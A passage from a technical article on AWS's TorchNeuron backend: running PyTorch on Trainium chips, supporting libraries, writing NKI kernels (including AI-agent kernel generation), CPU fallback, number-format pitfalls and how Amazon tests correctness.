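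AWS's *Pipeline Parallelism Overview* describes Amazon's earlier pipeline tool as "built specially for transformer based models", the design behind most language models. TorchNeuron instead uses PyTorch's own pipeline module. PyTorch still labels that module alpha and warns that its interface may change, so teams that use it may have to update their code.

### Libraries for training

Most developers don't write this distribution code themselves, because they use libraries built on PyTorch. AWS's product page for the Neuron SDK states that TorchTitan and Hugging Face Transformers work on Trainium "without modification". Further down, the same page says that TorchTitan and other libraries run "with minimal modifications". What a user has to install differs from one library to the next:

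| Library | Use | What a Trainium user installs besides TorchNeuron |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face libraries | Training and running many kinds of model | The published libraries |
| TorchTitan | Training large models | Amazon's modified copy |
| vLLM | Serving language models | The published library and an Amazon plug-in |
| vLLM Omni | Generating images, video and audio | The published library and an Amazon plug-in |
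| SGLang | Serving language, image and video models | The published library and an Amazon plug-in |

The Hugging Face libraries fit Amazon's claim best. Transformers provides ready-made models, Diffusers generates images and video, and Accelerate runs jobs on several chips. PEFT adapts a model by training a small set of added weights, and TRL trains models on examples or feedback after their main training. All five treat Trainium as an ordinary device, according to *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개*.

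The choice of library can greatly affect how many chips a developer needs. With PEFT, a developer can freeze the 70-billion-weight model and train 200 million added weights. The frozen weights take 140 gigabytes, and the added weights take 3.2 gigabytes (200 million × 16 bytes). Two Trainium2 chips can hold this with some room for activations, compared with the 12 needed to train every weight.

Hugging Face previously offered a separate library for Amazon's chips, Optimum Neuron, but now recommends its ordinary libraries. The two approaches differ most for big models. For distributed training on Trn1, Optimum Neuron required specially written model code, which Hugging Face's *Supported architectures* lists only for the Llama, Qwen3 and Granite families. With TorchNeuron, Transformers runs its own model code on Trainium.

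That code may not work for every model. In *Does Your Model Run on AWS Trainium?*, Corvoysier (2026) writes only that any Transformers model "may run", and introduces a public page for looking up which of the most popular ones do. Each entry gives the result, number of cores, peak memory use, running time and a script for repeating the test. The running time includes compilation, so it isn't a good guide to the model's speed once compiled.

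TorchTitan is PyTorch's platform for training large generative models, and it combines the methods described above. The phrase "without modification" is misleading here. AWS's *Neuron Open Source Repositories and Contribution* describes TorchTitan Neuron as "the Neuron fork of PyTorch TorchTitan", meaning a separately maintained copy, which adds support for Trainium. Its users may not have to change their own models, but they depend on Amazon to copy over improvements from the original, which is under heavy development.

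AMD also released a fork of TorchTitan for its GPUs in November 2025, according to PyTorch's *torchtitan*. AWS directs anyone who wants to train a mixture-of-experts model on Trainium to Amazon's fork, TorchTitan Neuron. The supported families are DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Qwen3.

### Libraries for serving

Besides running a language model, a program that serves one has to accept requests over the internet, add new requests to the batch as others finish, and manage the key-value cache for each conversation. vLLM does all this and accepts plug-ins for different chips. Biran (2026) explains in *Pluggable PyTorch LLM Inference Architecture with vLLM and AWS Neuron Backends* that vLLM finds these plug-ins through Python entry points, the feature PyTorch uses to load TorchNeuron. A chipmaker can therefore add its hardware without forking vLLM.

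But vLLM Neuron, Amazon's plug-in, also contains its own versions of the models. A model that vLLM runs on GPUs may not run on Trainium, because someone has to port it to the plug-in first. When the plug-in came out in beta in July 2026, it supported Qwen3-VL, which takes images as well as text, and two sizes of GPT-OSS. The October release added the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model and a speech-recognition model. To speed up this work, Amazon has released instructions that let AI agents port Hugging Face models to the plug-in.

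Some features depend on the chip. On Trn3, vLLM Neuron can store weights in a 4-bit format. This reduces the weights of GPT-OSS-120B to about 60 gigabytes, so they fit on one chip. In a 16-bit format, they would take about 240 gigabytes and need three Trainium2 chips.

In release 2.33, vLLM Neuron switched to what AWS calls native `torch.compile`. The plug-in already used `torch.compile` before then. An older AWS design page, *Compilation*, describes its backend, `vllm_neuron`, which took the FX graph from PyTorch and used XLA to translate it for the Neuron compiler. The new default uses TorchNeuron's own backend for that translation, though users can still choose XLA for now.

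On the old route, the plug-in compiled a NEFF file for every expected combination of text length and batch size, so six lengths and five batch sizes would make 30 files. More combinations meant a slower start but less padding afterwards. The Neuron compiler still needs fixed shapes, so the new route presumably involves the same trade-off. AWS reports a faster server start and higher serving speeds in version 2.33. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports that Trainium3 now appears on InferenceX, a public benchmark of serving speed and cost.

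Amazon released a beta of the vLLM Omni Neuron plug-in, which runs image and video models, on 30 September 2026. It first supported two versions of Wan 2.2, one that makes video from text and one that makes video from an image. This plug-in also moved to native `torch.compile` in October.

SGLang-Neuron, the plug-in for the rival serving program SGLang, is at an earlier stage. The November preview runs the language models GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K3, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3 on Trn3, and the image generator FLUX.1-dev and the video generator Wan 2.2 on Trn2. Customers with only Trn2 servers therefore have to use vLLM or another option for language models.

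For language models, SGLang-Neuron and vLLM Neuron can both use separate groups of chips to read prompts and write answers. Reading handles the whole prompt at once and keeps the arithmetic circuits busy, while writing produces one piece of text at a time, and the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. With separate groups, a long prompt doesn't hold up answers already in progress, but the reading group has to send its key-value cache to the writing group.

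If none of these plug-ins supports a team's model, the team can still compile it with TorchNeuron but has to write its own code for batching requests, managing the cache and dividing the model among NeuronCores.

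## Writing custom kernels, and what becomes of CUDA kernels

Serving programs such as vLLM get much of their speed from kernels handwritten for one kind of chip. On Nvidia GPUs these kernels are usually in CUDA or Triton, and Trainium can run neither. Amazon's language for writing replacements is the Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI).

### Why attention needs its own kernel

Attention is the step in which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. The model scores every pair of pieces, and an operation called softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1. The model then uses these weights to average a table of values.

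When written as ordinary PyTorch operations, this calculation creates a matrix with a row and a column for every piece of text. For 32,768 pieces, the matrix has about 1.07 billion entries and takes 2.1 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. A layer usually repeats the calculation in many parallel "heads". With 64 heads, the chip moves about 550 gigabytes to and from main memory as it writes the scores, reads them for softmax, writes the weights and reads those back. At the 4.7 terabytes per second that *A Multi-Engine Dataflow for MoE Decoding on AWS Tranium* (2026) gives for a Trainium3 chip, the transfers alone take 117 milliseconds per layer. Yet each head's input and output tables are only about 8 megabytes each, assuming 128 numbers per piece.

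Simple fusion doesn't solve this, because softmax divides each weight by the total for its row, and the total isn't available until the chip has processed the whole row. The solution is to postpone the division. Suppose a row has four entries whose exponentials are 1, 3, 4 and 2, and the matching values are 10, 20, 30 and 40. The kernel takes two entries at a time:

```
first two:   1×10 + 3×20 =  70     1 + 3 =  4
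last two:    4×30 + 2×40 = 200     4 + 2 =  6
totals:                    270             10     270 / 10 = 27
```

The kernel keeps only the two running totals and discards each block of scores after use, so the big matrix never reaches main memory. (A real kernel also tracks the largest score, to stop the exponentials from overflowing.) Programmers call this method FlashAttention.

A compiler that only fuses neighbouring operations won't find this rearrangement, and making it fast on a particular chip takes even experts a long time. *AccelOpt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that after Nvidia released its H100 GPU in 2022, attention kernels took about a year to reach roughly 37% of the chip's theoretical peak speed, and another year to approach 85%.

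### Inside a NeuronCore

AWS's *About Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI)* describes a NeuronCore as four engines that share on-chip memory:

| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor engine | Multiplies matrices on a 128 × 128 grid of circuits | `x @ w` |
| Vector engine | Combines tensors, or adds up their entries | Adding a bias |
| Scalar engine | Applies a function to each entry | The exponentials in softmax |
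| GpSimd engine | Runs general-purpose code that suits none of the others | Finding the largest entries |
| SBUF | Holds the data in use (28 MiB on Trainium2, 32 MiB on Trainium3) | Parts of `x` and `w` |
| PSUM | Collects the tensor engine's results (2 MiB) | Part of `y` |

Main memory holds everything else, but it delivers data at about a twentieth of SBUF's rate. Separate circuits copy data between main memory and SBUF while the engines compute.

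The engines also run at the same time, each with its own stream of instructions. In attention, the scalar engine can compute exponentials for one block while the tensor engine multiplies matrices for the next. An engine sometimes has to wait for another's result, but AWS says the compiler can insert these waits automatically, so the programmer writes a kernel as one ordinary sequence of steps.

The kernel's author does have to plan how data moves through memory. A GPU has caches, which automatically keep recently used data close to the arithmetic circuits. On Trainium the software specifies every transfer, so a kernel must copy data into SBUF before using it and copy the result out afterwards.

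### Why a CUDA kernel can't simply be recompiled

Here is a CUDA kernel that adds two lists of numbers:

```cuda
__global__ void add(const float* a, const float* b, float* c, int n) {
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n) c[i] = a[i] + b[i];
}
```

The function describes the work of a single thread, which adds one pair of numbers. The GPU runs thousands of threads, each with its own value of `i`. When some of them are waiting for data, the GPU switches to others.

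In NKI, the core of an addition looks like this, for a block of 128 rows and 512 columns:

```python
left = nl.ndarray((128, 512), dtype=a.dtype, buffer=nl.sbuf)
right = nl.ndarray((128, 512), dtype=b.dtype, buffer=nl.sbuf)
total = nl.ndarray((128, 512), dtype=c.dtype, buffer=nl.sbuf)
nisa.dma_copy(dst=left, src=a)
nisa.dma_copy(dst=right, src=b)
nisa.tensor_tensor(dst=total, data1=left, data2=right, op=nl.add)
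nisa.dma_copy(dst=c, src=total)
```

The Trainium program has no threads. One instruction adds all 65,536 pairs, and the program itself reserves space in SBUF and copies the data. To convert the CUDA version, a compiler would have to work out what all the threads compute together, divide that work into blocks, choose an engine and plan the transfers. This is manageable for an addition but much harder for a fast attention kernel, because its author has arranged the threads, shared memory and the GPU's special instructions to suit one generation of Nvidia chip. Even a perfect translation of those choices would be badly suited to Trainium.

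A Triton kernel is closer to NKI. *Axon* (2026) groups both with Google's Pallas as languages based on tiles, which are small blocks of a tensor. But Triton leaves most decisions about fast memory to its compiler, while an NKI author can make them directly. A developer can therefore reuse the plan of a Triton kernel more easily than its code.

### A matrix multiplication in NKI

The tensor engine accepts tiles of limited size, so a kernel for `y = x @ w` has to split up larger matrices. This one condenses an example from AWS (2024), with newer loop syntax and with the result tensor supplied by the caller:

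```python
import nki
import nki.isa as nisa
import nki.language as nl

@nki.jit
def matmul_kernel(xT, w, y):          # xT is x with rows and columns swapped
    K, M = xT.shape
    K, N = w.shape
    for m in range(0, M, 128):
        for n in range(0, N, 512):
            acc = nl.ndarray((128, 512), dtype=nl.float32, buffer=nl.psum)
            for k in range(0, K, 128):
                a = nl.ndarray((128, 128), dtype=xT.dtype, buffer=nl.sbuf)
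                b = nl.ndarray((128, 512), dtype=w.dtype, buffer=nl.sbuf)
                nisa.dma_copy(dst=a, src=xT[k:k+128, m:m+128])
                nisa.dma_copy(dst=b, src=w[k:k+128, n:n+512])
                nisa.nc_matmul(dst=acc, stationary=a, moving=b)
            out = nl.ndarray((128, 512), dtype=y.dtype, buffer=nl.sbuf)
            nisa.tensor_copy(dst=out, src=acc)
            nisa.dma_copy(dst=y[m:m+128, n:n+512], src=out)
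```

The two outer loops choose a tile of `y` with 128 rows and 512 columns. For each tile, the kernel does the following:

1. It loads a tile of `x` and a tile of `w` from main memory into SBUF.
2. The tensor engine multiplies them. The tile of `x` stays in the grid of circuits while the tile of `w` streams through.
3. The result goes to PSUM. The first multiplication overwrites what was there, and each later one adds to it. In the two-by-two example, the top-left answer of 19 would build up as 5 and then 14.
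4. After the last multiplication, the kernel copies the finished tile to SBUF, converts it from 32-bit numbers to the output's format, and stores it in main memory.

For two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the innermost loop runs 32 × 8 × 32 = 8,192 times. The NKI compiler unrolls Python loops, writing out every repetition as separate instructions, so this short function becomes about 25,000 instructions. NKI also has loops that run on the chip, for cases where unrolling would produce too many instructions.

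The kernel gives the right answer but leaves much of the chip's computing capacity unused. AWS's *Matrix multiplication* points out that each pass loads 160 kilobytes and does about 16 million calculations, or 102 per byte. A first-generation Trainium core needs 222 per byte to keep its tensor engine busy, so this kernel can't exceed about 46% of the engine's peak speed. It loads the same tiles repeatedly, reading 1.34 gigabytes in total although the two matrices take up only 67 megabytes.

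AWS's fastest version loads larger blocks and uses each many times before discarding it, which raises the figure to 683 calculations per byte. But the blocks have to fit in SBUF, and with 8,192 rows they take 22 of the first-generation core's 24 megabytes. A kernel tuned this closely for one generation may need new block sizes on the next.

### Attaching the kernel to PyTorch

The line `@nki.jit` marks the function for the NKI compiler. A second marker, `@nki_op`, registers it as a PyTorch operator:

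```python
import torch
from torch_neuronx import nki_op

@nki_op("mylib::matmul", mutates_args={})
def my_matmul(x: torch.Tensor, w: torch.Tensor) -> torch.Tensor:
    y = torch.empty(x.shape[0], w.shape[1], dtype=x.dtype, device=x.device)
    matmul_kernel(x.t().contiguous(), w, y)
    return y
```

The program can now call `my_matmul(x, w)` in eager mode or inside a compiled model. In a compiled model, the Neuron compiler links the kernel into the same NEFF file as the operations around it.

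NKI reuses a compiled kernel whenever the input shapes, number formats and fixed settings match. AWS's *NKI Language Guide* warns that if a kernel reads a global variable, NKI may therefore run an outdated version of the kernel and return wrong results. Such values have to be passed to the kernel as arguments.

For training, the operator also needs a backward version. PyTorch comes with a gradient formula for its own `mm`, but it can't derive one from a finished list of chip instructions. The developer has to supply it:

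```python
def save_inputs(ctx, inputs, output):
    ctx.save_for_backward(*inputs)

def backward(ctx, G):
    x, w = ctx.saved_tensors
    return G @ w.t(), x.t() @ G

torch.library.register_autograd("mylib::matmul", backward,
                                setup_context=save_inputs)
```

PyTorch computes the same two gradients, Gwᵀ and xᵀG, for an ordinary multiplication. The formula can use ordinary PyTorch operations, as it does here, or other custom operators. For attention, ordinary operations would create the 2.1-gigabyte matrix again during the backward pass, so a fast version needs a second fused kernel. A team that has a kernel only for inference therefore has at least half the work left to do before it can train efficiently.

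### What replaces a CUDA or Triton kernel

The easiest replacement for a custom CUDA kernel is often ordinary PyTorch code. Many custom kernels have a plain PyTorch version for testing, which the Neuron compiler can compile. The compiler also inserts ready-made NKI kernels for common operations, so a model may use them without any change to its code.

This works well if the original kernel only fused a few simple steps, but it can leave more demanding kernels much slower than they could be. Zhang and colleagues collected 14 kernels from real language models, most of them generated by Amazon's compiler. On average, these kernels reached 49% of the theoretical peak on the first Trainium chip and 45% on Trainium2. In July 2026 Amazon made a redesigned code generator the default on Trn2 and Trn3, so current versions may do better.

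If the code the compiler generates is too slow, the developer can look for a kernel in the NKI Library, Amazon's open-source collection. The library had 7 kernels in December 2025 and, counting the additions listed in AWS's release notes, about 97 by October 2026. They cover several kinds of attention, mixture-of-experts layers and the main parts of DeepSeek's models. AWS labels most of them experimental. The October release included a FlashAttention-2 kernel for Trn3, but only for the forward pass.

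Using a library kernel takes a few lines of code, though Amazon still changes the kernels often. In October, several got new arguments or output layouts. Amazon also changed the default number format of two 8-bit multiplication kernels, which alters results without causing an error. A team should compare the outputs again after each upgrade.

The last option is to write a new kernel. NKI left beta in April 2026, and a simulator introduced that month, still experimental, lets developers test kernels on an ordinary computer. The language has kept changing, so developers may need to update their custom kernels after writing them. The April version required changes to every existing kernel, the August version deprecated one kind of loop, and the October version changed how NKI processes Python code.

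NKI also can't express everything the hardware can do. *Exploiting Native Hardware Heterogeneity* (2026) found no official way to add custom code for the GpSimd engine to a kernel on Trainium2 or Trainium3. NKI offers only built-in instructions for that engine, and Amazon's separate C++ tool works only with the older chips. The researchers had to work out how Amazon's runtime loads GpSimd code and insert their own into the finished NEFF file, a workaround few companies would want to depend on in production.

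### Finding the operation that needs a kernel

A new kernel is worth writing only for an operation that takes up a large share of the running time. If an operation takes 0.3 seconds of a one-second training step, doubling its speed saves 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds for an operation that takes 0.03 seconds.

To measure this on Trainium, a developer records a few steps with `torch.profiler`. AWS says the recording must cover both `CPU` activity, which includes PyTorch's calls, and `PrivateUse1` activity, which comes from the Neuron runtime and the chip. A `NeuronConfig` object controls how much detail the profiler collects from the chip. Neuron Explorer then lists the ATen operators behind each call, so the developer can trace slow activity on the chip to a particular operator.

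The developer can choose a remedy by looking at how busy the engines are. If all of them are idle between operations, Python is probably the bottleneck, and `torch.compile` is a better first step than a kernel. If the tensor engine often waits while data moves to and from main memory, a kernel that fuses operations or reuses data could help a lot. If the tensor engine is already busy nearly all the time, a new kernel will help little unless it can avoid some of the arithmetic.

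Using a profile, Zhang and colleagues found that one of their kernels was using under 8% of the chip's arithmetic capacity and writing 1.07 gigabytes to memory. The cause was a loop that swapped the rows and columns of the same data 16 times. Moving the swap outside the loop meant doing it only once.

Neuron Explorer can link such problems to individual lines of an NKI kernel. Since October it has also shown which Python lines reserved the chip's memory, which helps when a program runs out of memory.

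### Having AI agents write the kernels

Few programmers know NKI, so Amazon and others have tried using AI agents to write kernels. On 30 April 2026 Amazon released Neuron Agentic Development, a set of open-source agents and instructions for coding tools such as Claude Code. The agents can write an NKI kernel from PyTorch or NumPy code or from a plain-English description. They also compile it on the chip, fix errors and analyse its profile.

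Amazon extended the tools to whole models in May, adding instructions for porting Hugging Face models to its NxD inference library and checking that the ported model gives matching results. It added a version for vLLM Neuron in August. AWS's announcements don't include success rates for either task.

Amazon researchers did measure a similar system for writing kernels. Tang, Huan and colleagues (2026), in *NKI-Agent*, gave an AI model PyTorch code and asked for an equivalent NKI kernel. The model could compile its attempt on a real Trn1 server, compare the output with PyTorch's on random inputs, and try again, for up to ten turns. They tested it on 150 tasks, 50 at each of three levels. These are the success rates for Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model they tried:

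| Task | One attempt, no tools | Up to ten turns with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 10% | 84% |
| Several operations fused | 8% | 74% |
| Larger parts of a model | 0% | 74% |
| All 150 tasks | 6% | 77.3% |

The tools clearly help. In a typical run, the model first called a function that didn't exist, then used tiles of the wrong shape, then got a wrong answer, and succeeded on its fourth turn. But the tools may not explain the whole gain, because Tang and colleagues also improved the model's instructions and credit this change with most of the progress on hard tasks.

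The model matters as well. On a smaller set of 60 tasks with the same tools, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 15% and Opus 4.8 solved 63%, so newer models will probably do better still. NKI also changes often, so an agent needs current documentation as well as what it learned in training. Amazon added `nl.matmul`, the function that didn't exist in the example, in April 2026.

Tang and colleagues tested the kernels for correctness but not speed. *AccelOpt*, from researchers at Stanford, AWS and the University of Toronto, starts with a correct kernel and tries to make it faster. One AI model reads the kernel's profile and proposes changes, a second writes the new code, and a third summarizes what worked for use in later rounds. The system keeps the fastest correct kernels and repeats the process. An earlier system, *Autocomp* (2025), used a similar search but chose from a list of optimizations that people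 had prepared.

The researchers tested AccelOpt on the 14 kernels described earlier, a benchmark called NKIBench. They calculated each kernel's theoretical peak from the chip's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. AccelOpt raised average throughput from 49% to 61% of that peak on the first Trainium chip and from 45% to 59% on Trainium2. On the first chip, its best setup made the kernels about 1.24 times faster and cost $139 for all 14. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 for many separate attempts gave almost the same speedup but cost about $5,800.

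Two of the kernels also had versions written by people. One is part of a Mamba model, and Amazon's tutorial optimizes it in stages from 28.4% of peak to 52.7%. AccelOpt started from the same slow version and reached 54.6%. The other is one of Amazon's sample kernels, which AccelOpt improved from 21.1% to 29.6%. The Mamba comparison is stronger evidence because Amazon had already optimized that kernel, while the sample may never have had much tuning.

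AccelOpt made little progress on kernels already above 80% of peak. It also struggled with a small multiplication that could fill only half of the tensor engine's 128 rows, and in some rounds it produced no correct kernels. The tests covered single NeuronCores, so they didn't include kernels that exchange data between chips.

Neither experiment started from CUDA code. To replace a CUDA kernel this way, a team would first need a plain PyTorch version of the same calculation. An agent could turn that version into a correct NKI kernel, and a system like AccelOpt could then speed it up. The team would also test the new kernel against the PyTorch version, so that version has to cover the special cases that the CUDA kernel handles, such as texts of unequal length. Testing only with random inputs of one fixed shape would miss mistakes in those cases.

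## Which PyTorch programs run unchanged, and which do not

Schultz wrote in Amazon's announcement that expanding to a new chip used to mean "rewriting and revalidating work that took months to perfect". TorchNeuron removes most of the rewriting for programs built from standard PyTorch operations, but users still have to revalidate them. A program can run on Trainium without an error and still produce different numbers, or produce the right ones far more slowly than expected.

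### Programs that stop, and programs that fall back to the CPU

A program may need changes to its software environment before it can run on Trainium. TorchNeuron requires PyTorch 2.13 or 2.14, so a project fixed to an older version has to upgrade PyTorch and any packages that depend on that version. Since August the Neuron SDK has also required NumPy 2.2 or 2.3. AWS's installation guide lists two versions of Ubuntu and one of Amazon Linux as supported, but *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* lists only Ubuntu 26.04 for the standalone package, so Ubuntu 26.04 is the safest choice.

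PyTorch has more than 2,000 operators, counting variants, and AWS publishes a compatibility table with the status of each. A model that uses 80 operators needs all 80, so the individual statuses are more useful than an overall percentage. AWS says the operators it has implemented are enough for many language, vision, video and state-space models.

If an eager program calls an operator that TorchNeuron lacks, the operator's inputs go to the server's memory, the CPU does the calculation, and the result goes back to the chip. This is called CPU fallback. The program prints a warning and carries on. With `torch.compile`, an operation that TorchNeuron captures but can't translate stops the compilation by default:

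| What the program contains | Eager mode | `torch.compile` |
|---|---|---|
| A standard operator that TorchNeuron implements | Runs on Trainium | Runs on Trainium |
| A standard operator that TorchNeuron lacks | Runs on the CPU, with a warning | Compilation fails by default |
| Python code that TorchDynamo can't capture | Runs normally | Runs, with a graph break |
| An operator that exists only as a CUDA kernel | Error | Error |

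So a script that works in eager mode can fail when the developer adds `torch.compile` to make it faster. One way round this is to keep the difficult operation out of the compiled graph:

```python
@torch.compiler.disable
def rare_step(x):
    ...            # the operation that TorchNeuron can't translate
```

PyTorch then runs this function in eager mode between two compiled graphs, using the CPU if necessary. This fails with `fullgraph=True`, which treats the graph break as an error.

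Even an operator that TorchNeuron supports can fail for particular shapes or number formats. AWS lists 21 fixes for compilation errors in the October release. One was for `masked_scatter`, which vision-language models use to insert image data into text. The compiler could need more temporary memory for it than the 24 gigabytes that a pair of Trainium2 cores has. Other errors affected `index_add` with mixed number formats, some transposed convolutions and Mamba models. Updating to the latest release may therefore resolve a compiler error without any code changes. AWS has since followed the October release with a patch version, 2.33.1.

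The quickest way to check a popular Hugging Face model is the public lookup that Corvoysier introduced. It covers models chosen by downloads and by how fast they are gaining attention, so it is less likely to include a model that a company designed for itself. A successful entry applies to Transformers' own version of the model, so a team that has edited the model's code has to test its edits.

### Packages with their own CUDA code

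CPU fallback works only for operators that have a CPU version. Many PyTorch programs import packages with their own CUDA kernels, which often have no CPU version. Installing these packages may also fail, because some compile their kernels on the user's machine with Nvidia's tools.

Amazon has written NKI kernels for several of the same calculations, according to the list of kernels that AWS publishes:

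| Package | What its CUDA code does | Possible replacement on Trainium |
|---|---|---|
| flash-attn | Attention in language models | PyTorch's built-in attention function, or an NKI FlashAttention-2 kernel (forward pass only, Trn3) |
| mamba-ssm | The scan at the centre of Mamba models | NKI's Selective Scan kernel |
| Deformable DETR | A form of attention for detecting objects in images | NKI kernels for the forward and backward passes |
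| Apex | The Adam update in a single kernel | PyTorch's own AdamW, or NKI's Fused Adam kernel |
| bitsandbytes | Storing weights in 8 or 4 bits | NKI kernels for other 8-bit formats; none for its 4-bit format, NF4 |

These kernels don't make the original packages work. A program that imports flash-attn still calls a CUDA function, so the developer has to replace the call. Sometimes this is trivial, as in a Transformers script where the developer can change `attn_implementation="flash_attention_2"` to `attn_implementation="sdpa"`, which selects PyTorch's built-in attention.

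The lack of NF4 matters more for cost. The frozen 70-billion-weight model from the earlier PEFT example takes about 35 gigabytes in NF4, so it fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU. In bfloat16 it takes 140 gigabytes and needs two Trainium2 chips.

Some model code falls back to plain PyTorch when a CUDA package is missing. The program then runs unchanged, but it may be very slow. For example, if the plain version of a Mamba model loops over 2,048 tokens, with three operations per token in each of 48 layers, a single forward pass issues 294,912 operations. At the 20 microseconds of overhead per operation assumed earlier, issuing them takes 5.9 seconds. Compiling the model removes most of that overhead, but TorchDynamo must unroll the loop, which produces an enormous graph.

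### Number formats that change the answer

TorchNeuron supports bfloat16, float16 and float32 natively, and most models need nothing else. Programs that use other formats need more care.

float64 runs as float32, which reduces the precision from about 16 significant digits to about 7. Most neural networks never use float64, but scientific models and tests often do. PyTorch's `gradcheck`, for example, tests a gradient formula by changing each input by a millionth and measuring how the output changes. For x² at x = 1,000, the gradient should come out as about 2,000. But float32 numbers near 1,000 are about 0.00006 apart, so 1,000.000001 rounds back to 1,000. The output doesn't change, and the estimated gradient is zero. The test fails although the formula is correct. Running `gradcheck` on the CPU avoids the problem.

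PyTorch uses 64-bit integers by default for whole numbers, such as a word's position in the vocabulary. According to AWS's overview of TorchNeuron, these run natively "for supported operations". But in version 2.33, the Neuron compiler still converts them to 32 bits by default. Both can be true if TorchNeuron overrides that default. Vocabulary positions fit easily in 32 bits, but numbers above 2,147,483,647 do not. In a recommendation system, a customer number of 3,000,000,000 would become −1,294,967,296 if the conversion wraps around, and the program might then look up the wrong row or fail. Testing a number this large would show whether the program handles it correctly.

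AWS planned to make native 64-bit integers the default in October but postponed the change to the next release. After the change, the compiler will reject some operations that it now converts with a warning, including matrix multiplications and powers of 64-bit integers. A program that runs today could therefore fail after an upgrade, unless the developer sets two compiler options to keep the old behaviour.

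The October release changed what happens when a program converts an integer to a smaller format. An 8-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127. The compiler used to turn 300 into 127, the nearest value available. Now it keeps only the lowest 8 bits, as PyTorch does on a CPU, which gives 300 − 256 = 44. Code that depended on the old limit now gives different results. Adding `torch.clamp(x, -128, 127)` before the conversion gives 127 on either version.

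TorchNeuron supports FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, only on Trainium3. The 70-billion-weight model takes 70 gigabytes in FP8 and would fit on one Trainium2 chip, but its weights have to be in 16 bits there and need two chips. FP8 comes in several versions. The NKI kernels whose default format changed in October went from e5m2 to e4m3fn, which rounds less but covers a smaller range. Before any scaling, e5m2 stores 9 as 8, while e4m3fn stores 9 exactly but can't go above 448.

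TorchNeuron also supports complex numbers, which some audio and physics models use. The compiler's published list of operations for the common complex64 format has more than 30 entries, including multiplication and logarithms, but no Fourier transform. Code that calls `torch.fft` is therefore worth testing early when moving a program.

### Wrong answers without an error

A handwritten NKI kernel must also be set for single or paired NeuronCores, whichever the rest of the model uses. Before version 2.33, a model with a mismatch could compile and return incorrect results. The compiler now stops with the error `NCC_EVRF066`, which the developer can fix by setting `NEURON_LOGICAL_NC_CONFIG` to the right number of cores. Setting `NEURON_ENFORCE_NKI_LNC_CONSISTENCY=0` turns off the check and brings back the risk of incorrect results. AWS also plans to change the default for kernels from one core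 to two on Trn2 and later servers, so specifying the number is safer.

Small differences are harder to judge, because some are normal. Fusion can change 256 to 258, as in the earlier bfloat16 example, even when nothing is broken. AWS's *Troubleshooting Guide for NxD Inference*, written for Amazon's older serving library, recommends comparing the model with a 32-bit version on a CPU or GPU, using both the generated text, piece by piece, and the logits, the scores that a language model gives to every possible next piece.

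Comparing the generated text can exaggerate an error or hide one. Suppose the reference model scores "large" at 10.01 and "big" at 10.00. If rounding lowers the first score by 0.02, the Trainium version outputs "big", and the two answers may differ from then on, although the scores are almost identical. But if "large" should score 10 and the next-best word 4, a fault that lowers the first score to 7 leaves the output unchanged. A better test is to give both versions the same text at every step and compare these scores, called logits.

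When a difference is much bigger than the usual rounding error, AWS suggests first checking whether the inputs differ, for example because two versions of the program split the text differently. Other possible causes are reduced precision, fused kernels and compiler optimizations. Running the model in eager mode without fusion helps narrow these down. If the error disappears, the compiler or the fusion is probably responsible. If it remains, the developer can compare each layer's output with the reference to find where the error first appears.

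### What one missing operator costs

A CPU fallback gives the right answer, so none of these comparisons would reveal it, but it can slow down a whole model. In a made-up example, suppose a model has 32 layers and one operator in each layer falls back to the CPU. The operator's input and output are 100 megabytes each, and data moves between the chip and the server's memory at 25 gigabytes a second. Each copy takes 4 milliseconds, so each fallback adds 8 milliseconds, and all 32 add 256 milliseconds to every step.

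If the step would otherwise take 400 milliseconds, the copies lengthen it by 64%, to 656. Over 100,000 steps, they add about 7.1 hours. If the CPU's own calculation takes 10 milliseconds per layer, it adds another 320 milliseconds, and the step takes 976. During training, the backward pass may also need a missing operator, which would roughly double the added time.

The chip may also sit idle, because a fallback has to wait for the chip to produce its input, and the operations that need the result have to wait for the CPU. On a server with 64 workers, all of them may fall back at once and compete for the same CPU.

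Where an unsupported operator occurs matters more than how many operators are unsupported. One that runs once per step, such as in the loss calculation, adds only 8 milliseconds in this example, and copying a 1-megabyte tensor for a fallback adds less than a tenth of a millisecond. Neither is worth much effort to avoid. If the operator runs in every layer, the developer can often replace it with a few supported ones. For example, `torch.addcmul(a, b, c)` is the same calculation as `a + b * c`, apart from possible rounding differences. If no combination works, the developer can write a custom kernel or ask Amazon to support the operator.

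### How Amazon tests TorchNeuron

Amazon uses operator tests from PyTorch, which run an operator on sample inputs and compare each result with a reference. A developer can look up an operator in the published results before renting a chip.

These tests allow for rounding. By default, PyTorch's comparison tool accepts a relative difference of up to 1.6% in bfloat16, which is reasonable for one operation. But in a model with 32 layers, an error of 1% per layer in the same direction would grow to 37% (1.01³² ≈ 1.37). Rounding errors usually cancel out to some extent, but a faulty kernel could be wrong in the same direction every time. Passing a test also doesn't prove that Trainium did the calculation, because an operator that falls back to the CPU can still produce the right numbers.

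Many faults also appear only when operations run together, at full size or on several chips. The October release notes have 14 entries under "Compiler bug", apart from the 21 compilation errors. Several of them are faults that a small test of a single operator could easily miss:

| What the test can leave out | A fault that AWS fixed in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Very large tensors | Some transfers into tensors of more than 4 gigabytes |
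| Operations that share memory | The compiler removed copies that a key-value cache needed |
| Exchanges between chips | On Trn3, some results came back incomplete without an error |
| Timing | Some models that exchange data between chips gave different results from run to run |
| Unusual values | Attention returned invalid numbers when every entry in a row was masked |

The last of these could affect an ordinary program. If a program pads its texts and also fills an incomplete batch with empty texts, the empty texts contain only padding, so every entry in their rows is masked.

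Amazon also tests more than single operators, using what Amazon Science calls a "thorough evaluation process driven by agentic AI". AI agents can write and run far more whole programs than a team of engineers could, so they are more likely to find faults that involve several operations. They could catch most of the faults in the table by comparing each program's results with a GPU's, but would miss all of them if they only checked that the program finished.

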